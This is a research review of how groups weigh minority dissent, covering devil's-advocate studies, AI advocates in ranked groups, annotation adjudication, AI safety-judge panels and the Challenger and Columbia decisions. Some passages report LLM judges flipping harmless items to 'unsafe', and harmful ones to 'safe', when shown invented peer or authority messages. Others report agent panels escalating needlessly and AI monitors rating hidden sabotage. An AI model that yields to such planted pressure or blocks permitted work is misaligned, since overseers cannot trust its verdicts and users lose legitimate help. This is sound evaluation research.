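One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate. Participants knew that the first privately agreed with the majority and that the second believed the case she was making, but they did not know the third one's view. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Participants then wrote down as many solutions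 as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any kind of advocacy, and the three kinds did not differ from one another.

Giving an advocate's verdict less weight is partly rational. In the hypothetical panel, a junior who is right 70% of the time and sincerely says "unsafe" shifts the odds towards "unsafe" by a factor of 7/3. An appointed advocate would say "unsafe" whatever she had found, so her verdict should not shift the odds, and only the evidence she cites should count. But this reasoning cannot explain why the advocate who was known to believe her case did no better than the others.

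Nemeth's explanation is that a devil's advocate shows no courage, because she was assigned to disagree. Nemeth also thinks the others interact with her differently because they cannot change the mind of someone playing a part. Someone who disagrees sincerely and persistently makes the others consider that they may be wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

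The result counts against making a worried junior tester the official devil's advocate. The role would give her permission to speak and perhaps some protection from a senior colleague's annoyance, but when she reported that the model had stopped refusing, the team might think she was only playing the role. The chair could give the role to someone else and let her report the discovery as a finding, with the transcripts open.

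These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate could easily be better than unanimous agreement and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. Schwenk's meta-analysis compared how well people judge with and without a devil's advocate, and Waddell and colleagues measured whether groups solved a mystery with a correct answer. Nemeth compared advocates with sincere dissenters, and measured what individuals thought or proposed after a discussion rather than whether a group decided correctly.

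*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) supports this ranking. In the experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, some with real disagreement and some with a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured, partly because it affected members' confidence.

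Devil's advocacy can also work alongside real dissent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, which tested whether they would persist with a losing choice. Groups were less inclined to persist when their members had really disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the advocate continued the disagreement when the dissenter would otherwise have dropped it. If so, a panel should not reserve the role for meetings where everyone agrees.

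### Giving the role to an AI

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe, and that constant opposition can strain their relations with colleagues. An AI system can object repeatedly without risking a promotion. It could also pass on a junior member's objection without revealing who made it.

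Soohwan Lee and colleagues tried both uses in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. The experiment, mentioned earlier for its visible rank labels, put 96 Korean adults into 24 text-chat groups, each with three "seniors", who controlled rewards, and one "junior". Each group decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe, proven option and juniors to prefer a bold one.

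Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the AI also accepted private messages from the junior, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this function, so the seniors could not tell which of the AI's points came from a person.

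| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI that also relayed the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling sidelined | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree and confident of being heard. Lee and colleagues had expected the relay to increase it, since juniors could object without the seniors knowing. Instead it fell, and juniors felt more sidelined. The interviews suggest that this was because seniors discounted messages from the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors whose reworded opinions were ignored felt that the group had dismissed them. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, seniors could ignore it without rejecting anything the junior had said, and some juniors were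 glad not to be the only one disagreeing.

The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion while composing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the conversation might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Juniors typed more with the relay than without AI, about 709 characters compared with 578, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

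Neither version seems to have changed many decisions. Across the experiment, groups chose the option the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. No option was objectively correct, so that figure is not an error rate. It also doesn't measure the effect of rank, because three equals who agreed would usually outvote a fourth member too. Participants played assigned roles, and only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, so the sizes of the differences in the table are uncertain.

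Unlike the juniors in this experiment, a junior on a red team would have evidence that others can check, and the AI could post a link to it. But if the AI presents the junior's finding as its own, it also hides the fact that someone who read all the transcripts considers the finding serious.

The AI label may itself act as a low-status cue. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt contributions from partners they took to be AI, but less so when AI agents made up a large share of the group. Lee and colleagues suggest asking every member to reply briefly to each AI counterargument before the group votes. That would make the counterargument harder to ignore, but they have not tested whether members would consider it more fairly.

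*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar reactions. One junior said that the AI advocate made disagreement less lonely but had a subtle effect on decisions, and another wondered whether it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. Some of the quotations closely resemble those in the 2026 paper, so the two papers may describe overlapping sessions and should not count as independent evidence.

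### When AI changed the decision

AI has improved group decisions in at least one large experiment where group members had no ranks. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when people agreed quickly without exploring the alternatives. It did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best.

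Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the best candidate. When the AI addressed the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and the same number did when it messaged each member privately. Groups the AI addressed as a whole also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without the AI.

We cannot tell how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for any candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout. That is useful when the majority is right, but an oversight panel needs to be careful with a tool that makes agreement more likely.

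The task was also fairly favourable to the AI. Members' information pointed to different candidates, so groups probably began with some real disagreement. Members could also consult their own information sheets throughout. A panel that starts out unanimous and relies on memory would be a harder test.

In a larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, each of which had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, some had a human one, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and the rest had no help. With the AI facilitator, the least engaged members took part more, and groups shared more information as a result. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. The results may differ from Córdova's because the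 facilitator in that experiment also challenged early agreement, whereas this one's job was to encourage sharing. The tasks and AI models also differed.

The closest test of an AI devil's advocate on its own is a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which groups made predictions about risk. According to the summary in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the AI challenged the group's conclusions and could improve decisions under the right conditions. But the clearest improvements come from groups without ranks. In the experiment that gave members ranks, the AI mainly changed how junior members felt.

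A panel that uses an AI advocate also has to decide whether the AI's objections count under an escalation rule. If one objection were enough to trigger an investigation, an AI that objects after every eight messages would trigger one at every meeting. The panel could instead count an AI objection only when a member adopts it, with evidence, in a private judgment.

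## Adjudicating disagreement among annotators and AI judges

An annotation project can produce thousands of disagreements, too many for a board to review, so most projects settle them by a fixed routine. Several people label each item separately, those who disagree discuss it, and a senior person decides whatever they can't resolve. If annotators accept a mistake out of deference, it can end up in a model's behaviour.

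### From several labels to one

SafeTutors is a dataset for testing AI tutors. It contains questions and conversations in which a student might, for instance, press the tutor for an answer instead of working it out. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had three groups of people check the dataset and measured agreement within each group by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

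| Annotators | What they checked | How they settled disagreements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six undergraduates | Whether the science is sound and the student's query realistic | Discussion | 0.82 |
| Three doctoral students with teaching experience | Whether the item really shows the risk it is meant to show | Discussion | 0.74 |
| 24 online workers with science or engineering degrees | Whether non-experts agree | Majority vote of three | 0.69 |

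A senior researcher in the learning sciences then settled conflicts between the groups, after which 91.3% of the items had consistent final labels.

The undergraduates were equals, so rank had little chance to distort their discussions, but it matters more at the last step. If a doctoral student and two of three online workers disagree, the senior researcher has an obvious reason to trust the student, who has taught the subject and knows the theory. Trusting the student may well be right, but the 91.3% figure doesn't show how often the senior researcher did so, or how many people had objected. Some objections also had no chance to arise, because each subject had only one doctoral student and a second expert checked just 30% of the items.

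Medical projects often explicitly give senior experts the final decision. In the eye-screening study *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists with at least three years' experience graded each photograph. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience chose the grade. One dissenting grader is therefore enough to escalate a photograph, and the consultant may side with that grader, but the final grade then depends entirely on the consultant.

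A consultant's errors can also spread to an AI system. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a project in which senior consultants arbitrated between two gradings of each image, and the final grades were the standard for building and testing an AI system. If a consultant regularly overlooks one kind of damage, the system can learn to overlook it too, and its misses will be scored as correct.

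### Adjudication by discussion

Sleep researchers divide overnight recordings into short segments and assign each to one of five stages. Two experts working separately agree on only about 83% of segments. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, first watched three certified sleep technologists resolve such disagreements around a shared screen. Over 106 minutes, they talked mostly about the grading guidelines. But the outcome sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, and jokes about a colleague's background or grading style occasionally distracted the group.

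Schaekermann and colleagues therefore hid the experts' identities and backgrounds when they moved the procedure online. Experts took turns reviewing the disputed segments and tied their reasons to specific rules in the guidelines. In the main study, 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases. In some recordings, the resulting changes were large enough to alter measurements that doctors use to choose a treatment. All of these experts worked anonymously, so we can't tell from the study how much hiding their identities helped. The evidence that perceived expertise swayed people comes from the small session with three technologists.

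Some disputes in that session ended as soon as the technologists adjusted the display and could all see the same feature, so they were not about judgment. In other cases, settling one segment led the group to agree on several that followed. This saves time, but one unwarranted concession could then decide a run of labels.

Experts may be able to resolve disagreements without meeting. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared panels of retina specialists who discussed images in person with panels whose members reviewed them remotely, in their own time. The remote panels' grades agreed closely with those from the in-person procedure, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Panels that graded specific features of the eye, instead of only the overall severity, needed fewer rounds to agree.

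None of this shows that discussion makes labels more accurate. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) note that researchers usually accept discussion until full consensus as the best standard for grading eye images. According to Schaekermann and colleagues, Krause's team found that discussion was better than majority voting at catching disease. But the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), measured errors against the specialists' consensus after discussion, so that consensus counted as correct even if the most senior specialist had talked the others into it. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* mentions the danger that vocal leaders will sway a panel, and reports that it matters how a panel of three experts resolves its differences.

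A fairer test compares the panel's answer with one that doesn't come from the panel. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) asked 51 people to put real questions to a search assistant, played by a human, and to rate their own satisfaction. Outside annotators then rated the same conversations, revising their ratings and consulting one another until they agreed. Their ratings partly matched the users' but also differed considerably. Annotators can evidently reach a consensus through discussion and still misjudge how satisfied a user was.

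An annotation project that stores only "safe" or "unsafe" loses the discussion behind each label, which is worth keeping even when the final label is right. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. All of them learned which difficult cases they had labelled wrongly, and some also read the experts' discussions of those cases. Reading the discussions significantly improved their understanding of why the correct diagnosis was right.

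### Disagreements without a right answer

Annotators could disagree about three things in the earlier example, where a chatbot told a user who had described a bad week the maximum dose of a painkiller. The first is whether the dose was correct. That question has a right answer, and a pharmacist should overrule everyone else on it. The second is whether the user was in danger, which also has an answer, but the annotators may not have enough of the conversation to find it. The third is how cautious a chatbot should be with an adult who probably just has a headache, which is a question of values. A senior annotator may know the company's policy better than the others, but seniority doesn't make her values more correct. If she overrules the minority on this third question, the final label won't show that reasonable people disagreed.

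*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed disagreements between physicians who had judged AI answers to health questions. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01). This suggests projects should fill in missing facts before they call in a senior physician. Doing so would not remove most disagreements, though, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

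*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a procedure that treats ambiguity and disagreement differently. It uses annotators' first ratings to score each item separately on how unsure individuals are and how much they differ from one another. If individuals are unsure, the project looks for more context. If they are confident but disagree, a new group discusses the item and writes a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang tried the procedure on rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is.

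| Remedy, applied to the worst tenth of items | Word similarity | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Context: fall in ambiguity | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion: fall in disagreement | 22.2% | 11.2% |

When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2% and 4% in the two tasks. Perhaps some people had agreed only because they were all guessing. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each item lowered both scores on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant when the analysis included items that received no remedy. Less disagreement is also not always better, because a guideline about toxic comments can make annotators consistent by requiring them to ignore what some people find offensive.

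Disagreement can also show where the instructions are unclear. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked on a project in which two experts had met weekly for six months to label tutoring sessions and revise the instructions. The researchers gave the earliest instructions to six AI models and measured how much the models' labels for each remark differed:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

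Here pᵢ is the share of models that chose label i, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if all their labels differ. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed remarks and gave reasons, and an AI model used these to rewrite the instructions. Models following the new instructions matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the instructions that had taken six months. The two experts had negotiated those labels, so a higher score means closer agreement with them but not necessarily greater accuracy.

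A score like D is a poor way to find minority concerns. If six judges split three to three, D is 0.39, but if only one judge objects, it is 0.25. A project that sends the highest-scoring items to its experts would look at lone objections last. It should review lone objections on safety questions separately.

### Keeping the whole distribution

The simplest way to preserve a minority judgment is to record the disagreement instead of adjudicating it. The painkiller item would then carry the label "one of three said unsafe", and a developer could train a model to predict that share instead of a single verdict. Chen and Zhang describe a growing body of work that uses such unmerged labels to build more accurate models, but they note that models trained this way can still misjudge social situations.

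Three labels give very little information about how a wider population would divide. If one annotator in three says "unsafe", the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%. Estimating real distributions takes many more annotators, which a project can probably afford only for contested items. Keeping the individual labels and the annotators' reasons costs almost nothing.

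Jury-style aggregation deals more directly with whose judgment should count. The project decides which groups should have seats, draws jurors from each, and takes the majority's verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a large pool of annotators has worked on crisis lines, and that 80% of this group considers the painkiller answer unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. A jury of five drawn at random from the pool would call the answer unsafe about 11% of the time. If three seats went to crisis-line workers and two to other annotators, the figure would be 65%.

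Neither jury is neutral. The random one estimates what most annotators would say, and the other gives extra weight to people with relevant experience. The advantage over a senior tie-breaker is that the company has to state its choice in advance, so others can challenge it. The company still has to decide what share of "unsafe" verdicts is enough to change the chatbot's behaviour, which is the same problem as setting an escalation rule.

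### Checking a senior's influence

A project can test whether its annotators defer too often to senior colleagues on questions that have right answers. It mixes in items with known answers and, when annotators disagree on them, counts how often the final label is the senior annotator's and how often that annotator was right. The known answers must come from a source other than the senior annotator, such as a later event or a laboratory test, because she would always be right if her own past decisions were the answer key.

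The following numbers are invented. In 100 disputes with two possible labels, the final label was the senior's 80 times, but the senior was right only 60 times. At least 20 disputes must therefore have ended with a mistake of the senior's. To learn more, the team has to fill in the whole table:

| | Ended with the senior's label | Ended with the other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior was right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
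| Senior was wrong | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Invented results for 100 disputes*

The senior annotator's label won 65% of the disputes in which she was wrong (26 of 40), while the others' label won 10% of those in which they were wrong (6 of 60), which suggests that the team deferred to her too much. Discussion was still worthwhile, because the final labels were right in 68 disputes, compared with 60 if the team had always followed her, but it corrected too few of her mistakes.

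The team sided with the senior in 80 disputes and she was right in 60, but that gap doesn't prove on its own that people were giving way irrationally. If they had no idea which of her labels were wrong, their best policy would be to follow her every time, which would make them right in 60 disputes. Following her in a random 80% of disputes would make them right in only 56 on average. The complaint against the team is therefore that 26 times somebody had the correct answer and could not get it accepted, not that the team sided with the senior more often than she was right.

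To find out whether a senior annotator wins disputes because of her standing, the team could hide names in a random half of them. If her label wins 80% of the time with names and 66% without (invented figures), the difference comes from her name, not her arguments. The team should also check whether the final labels are more accurate without names. If they are less accurate, her name was giving the others useful information.

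The check needs a fair number of disputes. With 100 disputes, the 20-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but the margin would be about 23 points with only 20, and the gap could easily be chance. If annotators disagree on 15% of items, getting 100 disputes takes about 670 items with known answers, which most annotation projects could manage over a few months. These items should be about as hard as the real ones, since people are probably quicker to contradict a senior when the mistake is obvious.

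### When AI judges see the same message

Many projects now leave part of the labelling to AI. Hazra and colleagues, for example, used a majority vote of three AI models to decide whether each tutor's response was harmful. These models learned from text by people who often defer to experts and majorities, and their outputs can show the same deference.

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six openly available models on six sets of content that other people had labelled harmful or harmless. Each model judged an item alone and then again after reading a message with the opinions of six invented peers. The peers all gave the wrong label in one version of the message and all abstained in another. The six models formed a panel, which flagged an item if at least four of them did.

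| Harmless items flagged as unsafe | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After a message from six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After a message from six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models rated it safe when judging alone and unsafe after the peers had rated it unsafe.

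Voting made matters worse because it exaggerates whatever most members already lean towards. If each of six judges independently raises a false alarm with probability p, the panel does so with probability

Σ C(6, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, for k = 4, 5, 6

If each model's rate were 36.4%, the panel's rate would be only about 13%, compared with 97% if each model's rate were 87.5%. Hu and Qu's more exact calculation, which used each model's own rate, predicted the 100% they observed. The panel could fail without the models copying one another because the shared message had already pushed most of them in the same direction.

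When a message contradicted the models' judgment, they switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" 17% of the time. Because of this bias towards caution, the panel missed only slightly more harmful items (7.7%, up from 6.3% when the peers abstained). A company might tolerate that, but a panel that flags everything gives no information about which items are harmful.

Hu and Qu also replaced the peers with a single "senior authority" who said that a harmful item was safe. Among items a model had first judged correctly, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99.4% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 75.8%, and two others about a third of the time. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B never changed theirs. Mistral had been among the models that peers swayed most towards "unsafe", so a model's resistance to authority does not reliably predict its resistance to peers. However, the authority pushed towards "safe" and the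 peers towards "unsafe", which may explain part of the difference.

These models are small, and none is recent. Hu and Qu tested four OpenAI models on fewer items. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way to the peers every time, GPT-4.1 mini 8–20% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 mini 12–58%, depending on the content. Newer models are evidently not always better at resisting peers. Telling a model to think independently did not reliably help either. In the one model with enough cases to measure, that instruction reversed 44% of the changed verdicts.

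An AI model acting as tie-breaker has similar weaknesses. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model read the answers of five others before it decided. Most models withstood one or two peers that argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. Accuracy also fell more when the peers were more capable, or when a single peer wrote at greater length. The peers had no titles, so the deciding models seem to have treated fluent and lengthy arguments as a sign of expertise.

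Independent first judgments are easier to get from AI judges than from people, because a developer can show each model only the item. If the judges must share a summary or a discussion, the developer can test them with and without it on items with known answers, as Hu and Qu recommend.

### When AI teams ignore an expert

AI teams can also give a real expert too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four models exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, the team imagines a crash on the moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. One model received NASA's reasoning about the items, and the team discussed its ranking for four rounds.

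Teams made errors 79% larger than the expert made alone when they did not know which member was the expert, and 82% larger when they did, so knowing did not help. In one discussion, the expert argued that a portable heater should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another model praised both sides' arguments and proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams did significantly worse the more their members compromised, and better the more the others deferred to the expert. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert.

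Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than finding it. Their results on standard AI tests support this less clearly, because the models differed in what they knew and the best-informed one changed from question to question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, teams were right 28% of the time without being told which member was the expert and 36% when told. The best single model scored 29%. Naming the expert clearly helped, but the teams still fell short of the 47.5% they could have reached by always following the right member. With only 100 questions per test, smaller differences are uncertain.

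These results seem to contradict Hu and Qu's, in which models gave way far too easily. The tasks may explain the difference. The moon expert faced three colleagues with their own views, and a ranking always allows a compromise. Hu and Qu's models had to choose between two labels and saw only opinions that agreed with each other. In both experiments, the models followed the prevailing opinion more than the evidence justified. This tendency has a benefit, since Pappu's teams lost little when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

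### Lone recommendations

A lone objection from an AI judge can also prevail for the wrong reason. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 600 scenarios drawn from reports on aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events, with four versions of each. In every scenario, an AI agent receives a request and should cooperate, refuse or escalate it to a higher authority. In one set-up, three specialist models looked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a final model decided after reading their advice.

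Mistral Small followed a lone specialist's recommendation 69.8% of the time when it was to escalate and 0.2% of the time when it was to cooperate. That would suit a company that wants a single warning to trigger a review. But Qwen 2.5 7B mostly followed lone recommendations to refuse, and Llama 3.2 3B mostly followed lone recommendations to cooperate. Swapping the final model could therefore reverse a panel's escalation rule without anyone deciding to change it.

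The specialists also made the system escalate more decisions unnecessarily. Averaged over eight models, needless escalations rose from 3.8% with a single agent to 28.3% with the panel, while overall accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. For most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists escalated less. All three specialists had instructions to look for risks, so a panel that included an advocate for cooperation might behave differently. A developer who wants a concern from a single specialist to trigger a review should write that rule into the software instead of relying on the final model to apply it.

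Discussion among AI judges can still be useful. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge questions separately and then discuss them in groups of three. One task was to rate how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour looked in 50 records, half of which contained hidden sabotage. On the sabotage records, the groups' agreed ratings were more accurate than the average of their members' first ratings. Suspicion stayed low on the harmless records, so the groups had not just become more suspicious of everything. The researchers also tested groups made up of copies of one model in two tasks. These groups gained nothing from discussion, much like Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges.

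### Testing panel designs on models

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason for caution about testing new panel designs on simulated people before real ones, even though such tests would be easy to run. Shao started with records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao then replayed each group with AI agents, one for each participant, each given its participant's original answer as a starting belief.

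Of the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. Simulated versions of those groups did so 85.2% of the time with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary mode and 95.6% of the time in its reasoning mode. The agents could agree without solving the puzzle. When Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing the cards' familiar letters and numbers with words, 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

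A company that tested its panel on such agents would probably overestimate how often minority views disappear among people. A more important problem for this purpose is that only 0.2% of the agents never posted anything, compared with about 20% of the human participants. Agents that almost always post are a poor test of a design meant to help junior annotators speak up. Shao studied one puzzle and mainly one model, so other simulations may be more realistic, but a company would have to compare them with real panels to find out.

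## Safety review boards and red teams

Most people in the experiments described so far had little to lose by speaking up, but the engineers who worked on NASA's space shuttles had careers, customers and superiors to think about. Some of them raised concerns before the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each of which killed seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the managers who approved Challenger's launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts to reconstruct how managers dealt with the concerns about Columbia.

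Both inquiries established who knew what, and where people stopped passing the information on. We can't use them to estimate how often a lone objection is right, because nobody investigates a launch that went well after managers overruled an engineer, and the witnesses had reputations to protect.

### The night before Challenger's launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas escaping through the joints in the boosters. Cold makes the rubber hard and slow to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

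That evening, 34 people at three sites discussed the problem by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Even on that flight, gas had got past the first seal in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black.

At this point the objection had the support of a senior executive, and no engineer at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. The resistance came from the customer, NASA. George Hardy, a deputy director at its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that the data did not support a temperature limit. He had a point, because gas had also got past a seal on a flight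 at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, but its four managers and about ten engineers took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but each stopped when he saw he was not persuading them. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided to recommend launching, and the engineers had no vote. When the telephone conference resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked for further comments, and nobody made any.

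The people with the final say never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to report it to the two levels of management above him. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter a problem for his own level, which had resolved it. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it. Lucas later said that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

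NASA's paperwork had also covered the problem in less and less detail over the previous two years. Aldrich went back through the readiness reviews, the formal meetings that certify each shuttle for flight. One early review gave figures for O-ring erosion. A review in early 1985 only referred back to it, and later ones reported another instance as not of concern. The papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention O-rings at all. Mulloy had placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters in the summer of 1985, but he waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge.

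### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied the launch films the next day could not see how much damage it had done. They asked managers to get someone outside NASA to photograph the wing in orbit, and other engineers made two more requests within the week.

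Two managers contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, who did want the pictures. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers heard that they would have to demonstrate a "mandatory need", but nobody told them what that meant. They also had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures.

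Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". In it he reminded his managers of the posters around NASA that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Rocha was his division's chief engineer for the shuttle and chaired a technical panel, but his position relative to the people who had already decided seems to have mattered more.

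Managers relied heavily on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they considered the expert on the shuttle's heat protection. Schomburg knew about the tiles on the underside of the wing, but the foam may have struck the leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels. He was not an expert on that material, and nobody checked the limits of his expertise. He told managers that any damage would be a maintenance matter after landing and that pictures were unnecessary. When Boeing analysts asked him why they were working so hard if managers thought the damage was minor, he replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise. In an email on 22 January, he wrote that a large enough piece of foam could cause the loss of the shuttle and crew, but that he expected only a shallow gouge this time.

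The engineers' doubts were stated less strongly each time somebody passed them on. The Debris Assessment Team considered adding a slide to its presentation to repeat its request for pictures, but dropped the idea. On 24 January it presented its results to the manager of the mission's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they had used a computer model on debris about 400 times larger than any in its test data. An hour later the manager summarised their work aloud for Ham's team, without the charts. Nobody in that meeting asked a technical question or asked whether any engineer disagreed. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it re-entered the atmosphere.

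Managers' failure to listen was only part of the problem, because the engineers themselves did not know how serious the damage was. The computer model had predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. They told managers that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult more experienced colleagues at another Boeing site. The team's dissent was that it could not assess the damage without pictures, but by the time this reached Ham, it sounded as if the team had found no problem.

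### Status, schedules and reporting lines

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents and concluded that employees' positions determined how much weight they and others gave to their information. Several details closely fit the research on status. Some engineers on the Challenger call had relevant information but kept quiet because they worked in another specialism or had not dealt with the O-rings recently. Schomburg's influence extended from tiles to a material he did not know well, much as a bomber pilot's rank gave him influence in tasks unrelated to flying.

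Both kinds of social influence also appear. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which is informational influence. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they had feared ridicule from peers and managers if they questioned the mission's safety, which is normative influence.

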